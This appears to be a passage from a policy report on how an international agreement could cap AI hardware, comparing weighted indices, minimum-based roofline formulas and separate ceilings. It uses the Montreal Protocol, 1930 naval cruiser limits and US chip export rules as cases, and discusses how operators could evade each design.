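The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows that governments can agree on weights that apply to their own production and consumption. To calculate a country's total, the parties multiply the quantity of each substance by its ozone-depleting potential and add the results. This potential is the ozone loss caused by a kilogram of the substance, divided by the loss caused by a kilogram of a reference chemical, CFC-11.

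The original treaty covered five CFCs, used mainly in refrigeration, foams, sprays and cleaning, and three halons, used to fight fires. The CFCs have weights from 0.6 to 1.0, and the halons have much higher weights, up to 10 for halon-1301.

Negotiators could agree on these numbers largely because they measure a shared harm. A kilogram of CFC-12 does the same damage whoever releases it, and atmospheric scientists can estimate that damage without knowing which countries would benefit from the answer. The treaty also lets the parties revise the weights as the science improves. Governments signed it in 1987 before they had settled the weight of one of the three halons, which they added later. The four dimensions of AI hardware have no equivalent to ozone loss, because the value of memory bandwidth, for example, depends on how the owner uses it.

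The original treaty also set limits relative to each country's own past, requiring industrialised countries to cut their weighted CFC totals to half their 1986 levels by the late 1990s. Suppose a country used 100,000 tonnes of CFC-12 (weight 1.0) and 50,000 tonnes of CFC-113 (weight 0.8) in 1986. Its weighted total was 140,000, so its limit was 70,000. If it halved its use of both chemicals, it would comply under any weights, because the same weights apply to both years. The weights mattered only if it cut one chemical by a larger percentage than the other. For example, it could keep using 50,000 tonnes of CFC-113 if it cut CFC-12 to 30,000 tonnes. If CFC-113 had a weight of 1.0, it would have to cut CFC-12 to 25,000 tonnes instead (own calculations).

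This flexibility helped win over Japan, whose electronics industry relied on CFC-113 as a cleaning solvent. Japan could protect that use by cutting other CFCs further.

An AI agreement could copy the design by limiting each party to a percentage of its own weighted total in a base year. The weights would be less contentious at first, but the mix of arithmetic speed and bandwidth would soon change, because arithmetic speed grows much faster. The limit would also preserve the lead of whichever party had the most hardware in the base year.

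The treaty puts CFCs and halons in separate groups, each with its own limit, so a country cannot offset one against the other. Under a single total, a country that gave up 1,000 tonnes of halon-1301 could have kept 10,000 tonnes of CFC-11 (own calculation). The grouping also limits the damage from a wrong weight, because an error in the halon weights cannot loosen the CFC limit. The treaty thus uses a weighted index within each group and a conjunctive rule between groups.

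The weights became less important after the parties agreed in 1990 to phase out these CFCs completely, because a total of zero is the same limit under any positive weights.

### The naval yardstick of 1929–30

Cruisers, the medium-sized warships of the period, were much harder to compare. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but had not limited the number of cruisers. Navies responded by building ships close to both limits, much as NVIDIA later designed the H20 to fall just below a threshold.

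A 1927 conference in Geneva tried and failed to limit total cruiser strength. The United States had few overseas bases and wanted large, long-range ships with 8-inch guns. Britain had worldwide trade routes to protect and wanted many smaller ships with 6-inch guns. Equal tonnage would not have meant equal strength, and the two navies disagreed about which kind of ship was worth more.

In April 1929 the American delegate Hugh Gibson suggested a formula, soon called the yardstick, that would adjust each ship's tonnage for its age and the size of its guns, so that governments could compare whole fleets using one number. American naval officers worked on versions of it, and President Hoover and the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, negotiated with the idea in mind. But the two governments never adopted a common formula.

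Choosing a weight for gun size would have decided the dispute itself. A high weight would have made the American fleet look stronger and entitled Britain to more ships, while a low weight would have done the opposite. No neutral measurement could have determined the right weight. An 8-inch cruiser could probably beat a 6-inch cruiser in open water, but it could not escort convoys in two places at once, as two 6-inch cruisers could.

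The London Naval Treaty of 1930 avoided the question by dividing cruisers into two categories with separate limits for each country:

| Country | Guns over 6.1 inches (tons) | Smaller guns (tons) | Total (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 180,000 | 143,500 | 323,500 |
| British Empire | 146,800 | 192,200 | 339,000 |
| Japan | 108,400 | 100,450 | 208,850 |

This is a conjunctive rule with different ceilings for different parties. The United States could have more large-gun cruisers and Britain more small-gun ones, and neither could exchange one type for the other to build a fleet that was strong in both. Common ceilings high enough for both countries would have allowed each 180,000 tons of large-gun cruisers and 192,200 tons of small-gun ones. Separate ceilings for each party would solve the same problem for AI hardware, but the parties would have to negotiate many more numbers.

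An exchange rate survived in one provision. The United States could build 18 large-gun cruisers, but it could replace each of the last three with 15,166 tons of small-gun cruisers. Since a large-gun cruiser was 10,000 tons, each ton given up allowed about 1.5 tons of small-gun cruisers. Replacing all three would bring the American total to 339,000 tons, the same as Britain's (own calculations). The negotiators seem to have set the rate to make the totals equal, not to reflect fighting value. Negotiators who cannot agree on what hardware is worth might still agree on a few specific exchanges whose results they can see in advance.

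## Minimum-based formulas that count only the binding input

Bell complained that no machine could deliver the performance that CTP implied. A formula that counts only the scarcest input avoids this problem, because it estimates a speed that real hardware can approach. Engineers already use such a formula, the roofline model, to find what limits a program on a given chip. It works less well as a cap, because a builder can own a lot of surplus hardware that the formula doesn't count and use it later.

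### Deriving the formula

Suppose a task needs F operations and moves D bytes between memory and the arithmetic units. On a chip with peak arithmetic speed P and memory bandwidth B, the arithmetic takes F/P seconds and the data movement takes D/B seconds. If the chip does both at once, the slower one sets the total time:

time = max(F/P, D/B)

Dividing F by this time gives the attainable speed:

speed = min(P, B × I)

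Here I is the arithmetic intensity, F/D. A task with high intensity runs at the peak arithmetic speed, and one with low intensity runs at a speed limited by the memory.

Engineers can add more terms to the minimum. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Time-Based Roofline for Deep Learning Performance Analysis*, for example, add one for the delay in starting each piece of work on a chip. Li and colleagues use the same form for the interconnect, multiplying its bandwidth by the number of operations per byte that chips exchange. With a further term for power, the formula covers all four dimensions:

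speed = min(P, B × I, N × J, W/e)

N is the interconnect bandwidth, J is the number of operations per byte exchanged between chips, W is the power supply in watts, and e is the energy per operation in joules.

Leaving out the interconnect can give badly wrong answers. *Ridgeline* (Checconi, Tithi and Petrini, 2022) analyses the training of a simple neural network on Intel processors that each perform 4.2 trillion operations per second, with 105 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 12 GB/s of network bandwidth. According to the two-term formula, arithmetic is the limit once the batch reaches 32 examples. But the processors must also pool their results over the network, which takes longer than the calculation for batches of up to 512. At a batch of 32, the network would therefore limit the system to about a sixteenth of the speed the two-term formula gives (own calculation).

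The rated speed of the links can overstate the effective bandwidth. When n chips pool their results by passing them around a ring, Li and colleagues put the effective bandwidth at n/(2(n − 1)) of the link speed, which is 57 percent for eight chips and close to half for a large group.

Power needs different treatment, because the energy for arithmetic and for fetching data adds up even when the chip does both at once. Verhelst, Benini and Verma (2025), in *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?*, calculate the energy per operation as the energy of the arithmetic plus the energy of fetching a byte divided by the arithmetic intensity (operations per byte). In their illustrative example, the arithmetic uses 0.5 picojoules per operation and fetching a byte from the outermost memory uses 100. Each operation then uses 100.5 picojoules at 1 operation per byte, but only 0.6 at 1,000. Counting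 only the arithmetic and this memory, 700 watts would be enough for about 7 trillion operations per second in the first case and 1,170 trillion in the second (own calculations).

Chips also differ in energy per operation, so the parties cannot simply divide a fleet's watts by the power ceiling and use the result in the minimum. An H100 uses about 0.71 picojoules per operation at its peak speed, and a B200 about 0.44. If the power ceiling equals the draw of 10,000 H100s, a fleet of 7,000 B200s exactly reaches it but has 1.59 times the arithmetic speed. The plain minimum would count this fleet as 1.0 at most, even though it has enough power to run all its arithmetic units at full speed (own calculations). A power term is only accurate if the parties know how efficient each fleet's chips are, and an owner would benefit from making its chips look inefficient.

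### What the minimum assumes

The formula assumes that a chip can calculate and move data at the same time. Wang and colleagues state that the shorter time has to overlap perfectly with the longer one. If a chip finished moving the data before it started to calculate, the two times would add up. A task that needed equal time for both would then run at half the speed that the roofline gives.

The scarcest input would matter less if arithmetic, memory and communication did not overlap at all. Suppose a workload spends equal time on each when it runs on a fleet at every ceiling. With full overlap, another fleet's relative speed is the minimum of its three values. With no overlap, it is their harmonic mean, which, like the minimum, belongs to the power-mean family. Fleet C would score 0.40 with full overlap and 0.77 with none (own calculations). Real systems have partial overlap, so the minimum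 probably undercounts fleet C.

The formula also gives an upper bound, which real programs usually fall short of. *KernelSight-LM* (Yao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that a plain roofline model was off by 22 percent in predicting how long individual steps of AI work would take on a new generation of chips. Adding correction factors learned from older chips reduced the error to 12.1 percent. A 22 percent error might be acceptable for a cap if it affected all hardware equally, but the corrections differ between types of work.

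### The H100 at different workloads

The H100's 989 trillion operations per second and 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth balance at about 295 operations per byte, as Ding and Diep (2025) also calculate.

Atmer, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Broadcast, Don't Replicate*, show how to calculate the intensity of text generation. Each weight (another word for a model's parameters) takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so

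I = 2 × tokens processed together ÷ bytes per weight

A single token therefore needs 1 operation per byte with 16-bit weights and 2 with 8-bit weights. The share of peak speed is about 0.34 percent either way, because the H100's 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast. The table gives more examples for 16-bit numbers (own calculations; the rows on text generation use LLaMA-3 70B):

| Task | Operations per byte | Share of H100 peak |
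|---|---|---|
| Text for one user | 1 | 0.34% |
| Text for 32 users | 32 | 11% |
| Text for 300 users, very short conversations | 300 | 100% |
| Text for 300 users, 4,000 tokens of conversation each | 79 | 27% |
| Multiplying two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers | 1,365 | 100% |

Longer conversations lower the intensity because the chips must also read a stored record of each one, called the key-value cache. For LLaMA-3 70B, Patel and Singh put this cache at 1.3 gigabytes per user at 4,000 tokens. Three hundred such caches add 390 gigabytes to the 140 gigabytes of weights that the chips read for every token. Users share the weights but not the caches, so the work that uses the caches stays limited by memory however many users there are.

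Processing a user's prompt is very different because the chips can work on all its tokens at once. Patel and Singh describe this phase as limited by arithmetic. For a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model, Ding and Diep find that the phase's intensity rises with the number of prompts and, up to about 10,000 tokens, with their length. Training also processes many tokens together, so most of its calculations resemble the one in the last row of the table, but communication between chips can still slow training down.

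Software can change the intensity too. If engineers compress the weights to 4 bits but still calculate in 16 bits, generating text for a single user takes 4 operations per byte instead of 1. The H100 then generates the text up to four times as fast, at about 1.4 percent of its peak computing speed (own calculation).

The balance point also varies between chips. Google's TPU v6e performs 918 trillion 16-bit operations per second with 1.64 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so its balance point is 560 operations per byte. On a workload with 300 operations per byte, an H100 could reach its full speed, but a TPU v6e could reach only 54 percent of its own (own calculation).

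### Choosing a workload means choosing weights

An agreement therefore cannot calculate effective compute from hardware alone. With ceilings based on 10,000 H100s, a fleet's speed as a share of the arithmetic ceiling is

min(x1, x2 × I/295)

if only arithmetic and memory matter. The simple minimum of x1 and x2 is correct for a workload of exactly 295 operations per byte. For any other workload, the memory value has a multiplier, such as 1/295 for text for a single user, and the interconnect value has a multiplier of its own. These multipliers have much the same effect as weights in an index, because they determine which dimension decides the verdict.

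The parties could name a reference workload and compare each fleet's speed on it with that of a fleet exactly at every ceiling. The table shows the results for four deliberately one-sided or balanced workloads, assuming each fleet has enough power to run its chips at full speed (own calculations):

| Reference workload | Limiting input at the ceilings | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
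| Balanced use of all inputs | all three equally | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Training with little communication | arithmetic | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Text for single users | memory | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Training with heavy communication | interconnect | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Highest result | | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Fleet B's owner would argue for a training workload and fleet C's owner for one with heavy communication, and both could give respectable technical reasons. Even within one type of task, small details can change the result. If the reference workload is text generation with short conversations, fleet B scores 1.11 at a batch of 80 tokens and 0.89 at a batch of 100 (own calculations). Negotiators could easily pick either batch size without realising that it determines whether fleet B is legal.

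Taking the highest result over several workloads makes this choice harder to exploit. But in the table, each fleet's highest result equals its largest value, so the rule has turned into conjunctive thresholds. This will always happen if the list includes, for each dimension, a workload that it strongly limits. The highest result can't exceed the fleet's largest value, because on any workload a fleet can outperform the reference fleet by at most its value on the input that limits the reference fleet. A shorter list would be more lenient, but the parties would then have to agree on which uses of AI hardware they don't need to worry about.

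For fleets far from the limit, the exact ceilings matter much less than the workload. On the balanced workload, fleet C would still pass if the parties halved the interconnect ceiling, because its interconnect value would rise only to 0.8. Cutting the arithmetic ceiling would have no effect. The verdict is this stable only because the formula leaves out most of fleet C's hardware.

### Idle surplus

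Under the plain minimum, fleet C scores 0.4 because of its slow links, although its other three values are all at least 1.2. If the operator installs faster links that raise the interconnect value to 1.2, the fleet's score triples to 1.2. The fleet goes from 60 percent below the cap to 20 percent above it without any new processors.

Until then the extra processors are surplus, at least for a workload that needs fast links. But an agreement also needs to limit how much a party could do after leaving it, or after secretly breaking it for a few weeks. The second-smallest value is more useful for this than the smallest, because it is what the fleet would count as after an upgrade to its scarcest input. This value is 0.9 for fleet A, 0.7 for fleet B and 1.2 for fleet C.

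The rule does not limit how much a party holds of the non-binding inputs. A party could hold ten times the ceiling for arithmetic, memory and power and still count as 0.9 if its links were slow enough. Upgrading the links would then raise its count to 10. The other two rules would put this fleet over the cap even before the upgrade, since its largest value is 10 and its equal-weight index is 7.7 (own calculations).

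A builder who wanted to keep this option would choose a scarce input that is quick to add. Processors are a poor choice because they are the most closely controlled part of the system and take a long time to make. Memory is also difficult, since manufacturers usually put it in the same package as the processor. Links are probably the easiest, because an operator can store switches and cables in a warehouse or buy them from ordinary network suppliers. In some hardware, the manufacturer may have slowed the links only in software. Under this rule, a reliable reading of 0.4 on the links proves compliance, but an inspector would have to keep checking that nobody had upgraded them.

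### The US rule of October 2022

The first US controls on AI chips worked like a minimum. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the October 2022 rule applied only to chips that met two conditions at the same time:

- TPP of at least 4,800
- total input and output bandwidth of at least 600 GB/s, counting both directions

The bandwidth condition covered traffic with other chips but excluded traffic with the chip's working memory. Dividing each figure by its threshold turns the two conditions into one:

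min(TPP ÷ 4,800, bandwidth ÷ 600) ≥ 1

This is a joint trigger, so a chip of any speed could avoid the control if its bandwidth was below 600 GB/s.

NVIDIA used this gap almost immediately. The rule covered its A100 and H100, and Fortune (2023) reports that the controls threatened to cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and later the H800 for the Chinese market. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe their silicon as basically identical to the originals, but with less bandwidth and, in the H800, slower 64-bit arithmetic, which matters little for AI. The A800's links run at 400 GB/s, compared with 600 GB/s on the A100, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. At least two large server makers in China were already offering the A800, one in a product that had previously used the A100.

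The table applies the formula to all four chips (own calculations, counting only the main links between chips):

| Chip | TPP ÷ 4,800 | Bandwidth ÷ 600 GB/s | Smaller value | Controlled in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| A800 | 1.04 | 0.67 | 0.67 | no |
| H100 | 3.30 | 1.50 | 1.50 | yes |
| H800 | about 3.3 | below 1 | below 1 | no |

The H800's arithmetic performance was more than three times the threshold. An equal-weight index of the two ratios would have covered it even with no links, because it would still have scored 1.65. The same index would have missed the A800, which would have scored 0.85, while separate limits would have covered both chips.

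The Bureau had at least tried to prevent rapid conversion. As ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) records, the rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed bandwidth, so a manufacturer could not escape it by slowing the links in software that the buyer could later change. NVIDIA said that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, according to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*. An AI hardware agreement could include a similar clause, but the clause would not stop an operator from buying extra switches for a whole fleet.

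Limiting link speed was reasonable because large training runs need a lot of communication between chips, but the amount depends on software as well as on the task. If engineers reorganise training so that the chips exchange a third less data per operation, 400 GB/s links support the same training speed as 600 GB/s links did before (own calculation). The Chinese company DeepSeek appears to have done something similar. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite reports that it trained its models on a few thousand H800s and made up for their lower bandwidth by dividing the work between chips more efficiently. Which input was binding in 2022 therefore depended partly on how engineers had written their software.

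The Bureau of Industry and Security asked in 2022 for comments on whether to control a broader or different range of chips. A year later it dropped the joint trigger. An official quoted in Export Compliance Daily said the new rule restricted chips that exceeded "either of the two parameters", meaning TPP and the new measure of performance density. The Bureau explained that some chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. With a TPP of 4,992, the A800 was now above the main threshold regardless of its bandwidth.

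This change greatly reduced the arithmetic speed buyers could get. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare NVIDIA's B300, the fastest chip available in the United States in their data, with the fastest chip NVIDIA could have exported under each set of rules. The B300 has 3.54 times the TPP of the best chip allowed by the 2022 rule, but 23.6 times that of the best chip allowed by the 2025 thresholds. These ratios leave out links and memory, so they exaggerate how close the H800 came to an unrestricted chip. They also exaggerate how far behind the H20 was, since its memory was faster than the H100's.

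### Supplying a scarce input by another route

Even memory bandwidth may not stay scarce, as the formula assumes it will. Atmer and colleagues propose a data centre in which a central server broadcasts a model's weights over optical fibre to 80,000 chips. Each chip would receive 3.2 TB/s, almost as much as an H100 reads from its own memory, and would use the weights as they arrive without storing them. The chips would still need local memory for users' conversations. The researchers calculate that this design would remove 39 to 82 percent of the data centre's fast memory and generate text at 0.96 to 1.57 times the speed of a conventional system. Nobody has yet confirmed these figures on working hardware.

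Such a design would make memory bandwidth very hard to define. The central server would read the weights at 25.6 TB/s, about as fast as eight H100s read from their memory. But because every chip can use the same stream, the 80,000 chips together would receive 256,000 TB/s (own calculations). Inspectors who measured only the central server's memory would miss almost all of that bandwidth.

The loophole is especially large under a minimum-based formula. A chip could have an H100's arithmetic speed, a tenth of its local memory bandwidth and a fibre connection of 3.2 TB/s. A fleet of 100,000 such chips has an arithmetic value of 10 and a memory value of 1.0, so it counts as 1.0 at most. Yet it could read weights over the fibre about 9.6 times as fast as 10,000 H100s when generating text in short conversations (own calculations). Classifying the fibre as interconnect would not close the loophole,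 because a high interconnect value can't raise the minimum. A conjunctive rule would reject the fleet on its arithmetic value alone.

A similar effect is possible without broadcasting. Ding and Diep, who work for the chip company Celestial AI, describe its optical system for connecting up to 16 AI chips to 32 terabytes of shared memory. In their simulations, it raises the rate at which the chips run a 405-billion-parameter model by up to 3.66 times. Outside tests would be more convincing, since the company developed the system itself. But the basic idea of moving memory out of the chip's package does not depend on these numbers.

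More on-chip memory can also help. Verhelst and colleagues point out that it lets the chip reuse data it would otherwise fetch again, which raises the arithmetic intensity. If a chip fetches each byte half as often, a task limited by memory can run twice as fast, even though none of the four measured dimensions has changed.

The parties could close part of this gap by measuring how fast each chip can receive data from all outside sources, including fibre and shared memory. This measurement would count the broadcast 80,000 times, once for each chip that uses it, which is correct for a measure of capability. It would not capture better reuse of data inside the chip, so the parties would still need to update the reference workloads regularly.

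### Adding up several sites

A national cap raises one more question, because most parties will have more than one data centre. Suppose that one site has an arithmetic value of 2 and an interconnect value of 0, and another has 0 and 2. The agreement can combine them in two ways:

- Take the minimum at each site and add the results: min(2, 0) + min(0, 2) = 0
- Add up each dimension and then take the minimum: min(2 + 0, 0 + 2) = 2

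The party is far below the cap if each site is scored separately, but at twice the cap if the sites are scored together. Scoring sites separately can never give a higher result than scoring them together, so it never leaves a party worse off.

The difference can also be large for ordinary sites. If one party owned both fleet B and fleet C, the sum of their minima would be 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Their combined totals are 2.1 for arithmetic, 2.8 for memory, 1.4 for interconnect and 1.9 for power, so the minimum for the combined fleet is 1.4. A weighted index avoids the problem because it gives 2.05 whether the fleets are scored separately and added or scored together (own calculations).

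Neither order is always right. Memory at one site usually cannot supply data fast enough to processors at another, because 10,000 H100s read 33,500 TB/s from their own memory, far more than an ordinary connection between data centres could carry. Taking totals first would so overstate what two separate sites can do on a single task. Adding the sites' separate minima is more accurate for such a task as long as the equipment stays where it is.

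But sites can divide the work in other ways. A site with fast arithmetic could process users' prompts and send the results to a site with a lot of memory bandwidth, which would generate the text. For LLaMA-3 70B, the first site would send about 1.3 gigabytes for a prompt of 4,000 tokens. Together, the two sites could be much more useful than the sum of their minima implies.

Operators can also move equipment between sites. If the first site is a warehouse of processors and the second a warehouse of switches, an operator could use a few trucks to combine them into one working cluster with a value of 2 for both. Totals are safer for equipment that is easy to move, even though they penalise a party whose sites do work separately.

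## Rules that mix the three designs

Separate ceilings cannot stop a builder from reaching all of them at once. A limit on the total can, and the United States reportedly added one in April 2025. According to a Reuters report in The Sun Daily's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* (2025), Intel told customers that a chip would need an export licence if it reached any of three limits:

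- 1,400 GB/s of total DRAM bandwidth
- 1,100 GB/s of input/output bandwidth, which is close to interconnect bandwidth
- 1,700 GB/s for the two together

### A box with one corner cut off

On a graph with DRAM bandwidth along the bottom and input/output bandwidth up the side, the first two limits form a rectangle. Its far corner is at 1,400 GB/s of DRAM bandwidth and 1,100 GB/s of input/output bandwidth, a total of 2,500 GB/s. The third limit is a diagonal line that cuts off this corner, removing 21 percent of the rectangle (own calculation). The line meets the right edge where input/output bandwidth is 300 GB/s and the top edge where DRAM bandwidth is 600 GB/s.

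A chip with 900 GB/s of input/output bandwidth must therefore stay below 800 GB/s of DRAM bandwidth, although the DRAM limit alone would allow almost 1,400. The H20 has 900 GB/s of input/output bandwidth and 4,000 GB/s of DRAM bandwidth, so NVIDIA would have had to cut the DRAM bandwidth by more than 80 percent to avoid the licence requirement without slowing the links.

The third number is useful only between 1,400 and 2,500. At 2,500 or more it would rule out no additional chips, and at 1,400 or less it would make the DRAM limit redundant. Dividing each bandwidth by its own limit turns the total into an index with weights of 0.82 for DRAM and 0.65 for input/output, which sum to 1.47 (own calculation). If the weights summed to 1, every chip within both ceilings would already pass the index. Negotiators who add an index to separate ceilings therefore need weights that sum to more than 1 for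 the index to have any effect.

The total also makes it harder to gain an advantage from how bandwidth is classified, because a link to remote memory adds the same amount whether it counts as DRAM or input/output bandwidth, as long as both categories count traffic the same way.

Adding the two bandwidths is simple because they have the same unit. It also fixes the exchange rate at one to one, so nobody has to negotiate it, but that rate may not reflect what each bandwidth is worth. With four dimensions, the parties would have to normalise the values before adding them. If they wanted a limit on every dimension and every combination of dimensions, they would need 15 numbers instead of four.

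Designers seem to have treated these limits like the earlier ones. Tom's Hardware reports that the RTX 6000D, which NVIDIA designed to comply with the export rules, has a memory bandwidth of around 1,398 GB/s, though NVIDIA has not published formal specifications. That would leave less than 302 GB/s for input and output. Two of these chips would need about 50 milliseconds to read the parameters of LLaMA-3 70B, compared with 17.5 milliseconds for two H20s (own calculations, assuming they had enough memory). So the limits reduced what a compliant chip could do for a single user.

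### The evidence for the limits and their present status

The evidence for these three numbers is weaker than for the other US thresholds. Intel emailed them to its Chinese customers, according to Asia Business Daily's *NVIDIA and AMD Followed by Intel... US Expands Export Controls on China*. Both news reports rely on the Financial Times, and Intel did not immediately respond to Reuters. The two reports differ slightly on whether a chip exactly at a limit needs a licence.

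AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, confirms that a new licence requirement applied to its MI308 chips and might cost the company up to about $800 million. The filing gives no bandwidth figures.

The requirement is probably still in force. In August 2025 the US government granted licences for some H20 shipments, but NVIDIA still needed a licence to sell the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of January 2026 changed how officials review applications but not which chips need a licence. An H20 is well below both thresholds in that rule but would still need a licence under the April limits. In November 2026 the Bureau described its new requirements for five other countries as additional to the current ones. None of this confirms that the three numbers are unchanged.

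The question currently matters less for NVIDIA. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the company has stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and has not publicly explained why.

### Interconnect as a gate

A second kind of mixed rule uses one dimension to decide which hardware to group together and another to measure the group. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose such a rule in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. Their draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require parties to keep every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

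A cluster is covered if the TPP of its chips adds up to more than 253,440, which equals 16 H100s. Chips count as a networked cluster on any one of three grounds:

- they are physically in the same place
- the bandwidth between separate servers totals more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s)
- they are networked to perform workloads together

Interconnect bandwidth acts as a gate here because it determines which chips go into the sum but adds nothing to it. Suppose two sites in different cities have 12 H100s each and do not work together. If the link between them goes from 24 to 26 Gbit/s, the two clusters of 12 become one cluster of 24, which is covered. Making the link another hundred times faster would not change that total.

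In a weighted index, a small increase in interconnect bandwidth barely changes the score, while a large one can breach the cap by itself. If interconnect has a weight of 0.2 and a ceiling of 25 Gbit/s, going from 24 to 26 Gbit/s would add only 0.016 to the score. A hundredfold increase from 26 to 2,600 Gbit/s would add 20.6, which breaches the cap even with no chips (own calculations).

A gate also stops a builder from using moderately slow links to fit more arithmetic under the cap, which an index or a minimum would allow. The 25 Gbit/s gate (about 3.1 GB/s) is about 0.35 percent of the speed of one H100's links. If fleet C were in one place, it would count as 18,000 H100-equivalents despite its slow links (own calculations, with ceilings based on 10,000 H100s). CTP, an earlier mixed formula, instead used link speed to discount each additional processor.

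A test based on bandwidth alone would be easy to evade. An operator could keep a thousand chips in one hall and network them only after the inspectors had left. Because co-location is enough by itself, three servers with eight H100s each in one building are a covered cluster even if they aren't connected.

Joint use covers the opposite case, in which distant chips with slow connections train one model using software that rarely sends data between them. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, using 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. Ten such groups together would need 73 days if the slow connections caused no delay (own calculation).

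The 25 Gbit/s bandwidth figure is a compromise. Scher and colleagues chose it because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary users should not cross it by accident. Read literally, "any set of AI chips" above the threshold would include 17 H100s in 17 countries. Scher and colleagues probably mean chips that meet one of the three grounds, but a treaty would have to make this explicit.

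The US rule of November 2026 also adds up TPP and uses a gate, but the gate depends on how data centres work together, not on a bandwidth figure. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), replicating data as a unified whole can be enough to link two sites. This test avoids an arbitrary number, but inspectors have to know what the operators are doing. Use can also change while the hardware stays the same. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner starts serving restricted customers.

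The easiest way for a builder to get around a gate is to own many small groups of chips. The MIRI draft addresses this outside the formula, by forbidding parties to split up clusters or rotate chips among sites to avoid monitoring. Enforcing that ban depends on finding groups of 16 chips or fewer, but MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that clusters of this size probably cannot be monitored reliably.

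The other gap is that the threshold doesn't count memory. A party could put 107 H20s in one room without reaching the threshold, because each has a TPP of only 2,368. Together they would have eight times the memory bandwidth of 16 H100s (own calculation). Scher and colleagues accept such gaps because they consider memory less important than operations per second, and because their draft restricts training but lets people keep running existing models. They add that if a model capable of catastrophic harm already existed, governments would have to control the running of models too. In that case, the lack of a memory limit would be much harder to defend.

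### Outer ceilings for an index or a minimum

An index and a minimum-based cap both let a party exceed individual ceilings, sometimes by a lot. The parties could limit this by keeping the existing ceilings as reference values and adding a higher outer ceiling on each dimension:

- **Index with ceilings:** (x1 + x2 + x3 + x4)/4 ≤ 1 and max(x1, x2, x3, x4) ≤ 1.5
- **Minimum with ceilings:** min(x1, x2, x3, x4) ≤ 1 and max(x1, x2, x3, x4) ≤ 1.5

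Fleet B has a memory value of 1.6, and fleet C has an arithmetic value of 1.8, so both fail both rules. But the operators could comply at a much lower cost than under ordinary conjunctive thresholds. The table shows the share of chips each would have to switch off, assuming that all chips in a fleet are alike (own calculations):

| Rule | Fleet B | Fleet C |
|---|---|---|
| Every value ≤ 1 | 37.5% | 44% |
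| Index ≤ 1 | none | 13% |
| Index ≤ 1, every value ≤ 1.5 | 6% | 17% |
| Index ≤ 1, every value ≤ 1.75 | none | 13% |
| Minimum ≤ 1 | none | none |
| Minimum ≤ 1, every value ≤ 1.5 | 6% | 17% |
| Minimum ≤ 1, every value ≤ 1.75 | none | 3% |

### How ceilings improve an index

The index still blocks a generalist at 1.5 on every dimension, which separate ceilings of 1.5 would permit. The outer ceilings limit how much a party can gain when the weights are wrong. With the earlier product formula for capability and its invented powers of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the best permitted fleets have these capabilities (own calculations):

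| Weights: arithmetic, memory, interconnect, power | Index alone | With outer ceilings of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.67 | 1.19 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 | 1.75 | 1.35 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 | 2.11 | 1.38 |

Outer ceilings help most when the index's weights are poorly chosen. If an important dimension had a weight of zero, the index alone would put no limit on capability, but an outer ceiling of 1.5 would keep it from exceeding 1.5. With a weight of 0.1 on memory, a party could own about 6,400 of OpenAI's memory-heavy Jalapeño chips under the index alone, giving it 2.9 times the memory ceiling. Adding an outer ceiling of 1.5 would reduce that to about 3,260 chips (own calculations).

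The effect on sensitivity is mixed. Fleets B and C now fail under any weights, so their owners would argue about the outer ceiling instead, since fleet B complies if the ceiling rises from 1.5 to 1.6. For fleets that stay below the outer ceilings, the weights matter as much as before. The parties also have to negotiate at least eight numbers, compared with four for conjunctive thresholds. These are four reference values, three weights (the fourth follows because they sum to 1) and at least one outer ceiling.

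The outer ceilings make it a little easier to verify compliance from one dimension. Under the equal-weight index alone, a power reading proves a violation only if it is above 4. With the outer ceilings, a reading above 1.5 is enough, although fleet C's reading of 1.2 would still be inconclusive.

### How ceilings change a minimum

The main worry with a minimum-based cap is idle surplus. The most direct remedy would limit how far each value can exceed the smallest one, for example to 0.5. Fleets B and C would both fail this limit, because their largest surpluses are 1.3 and 1.4.

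But this remedy can reward a party for buying more hardware. Suppose a fleet is at 0.3 for arithmetic and 0.9 for everything else. Its surplus is 0.6, so the fleet fails. If the owner buys processors and raises arithmetic to 0.4, the surplus falls to 0.5 and the fleet complies. Fixed outer ceilings avoid this problem because, with them, adding hardware can never turn a violation into compliance.

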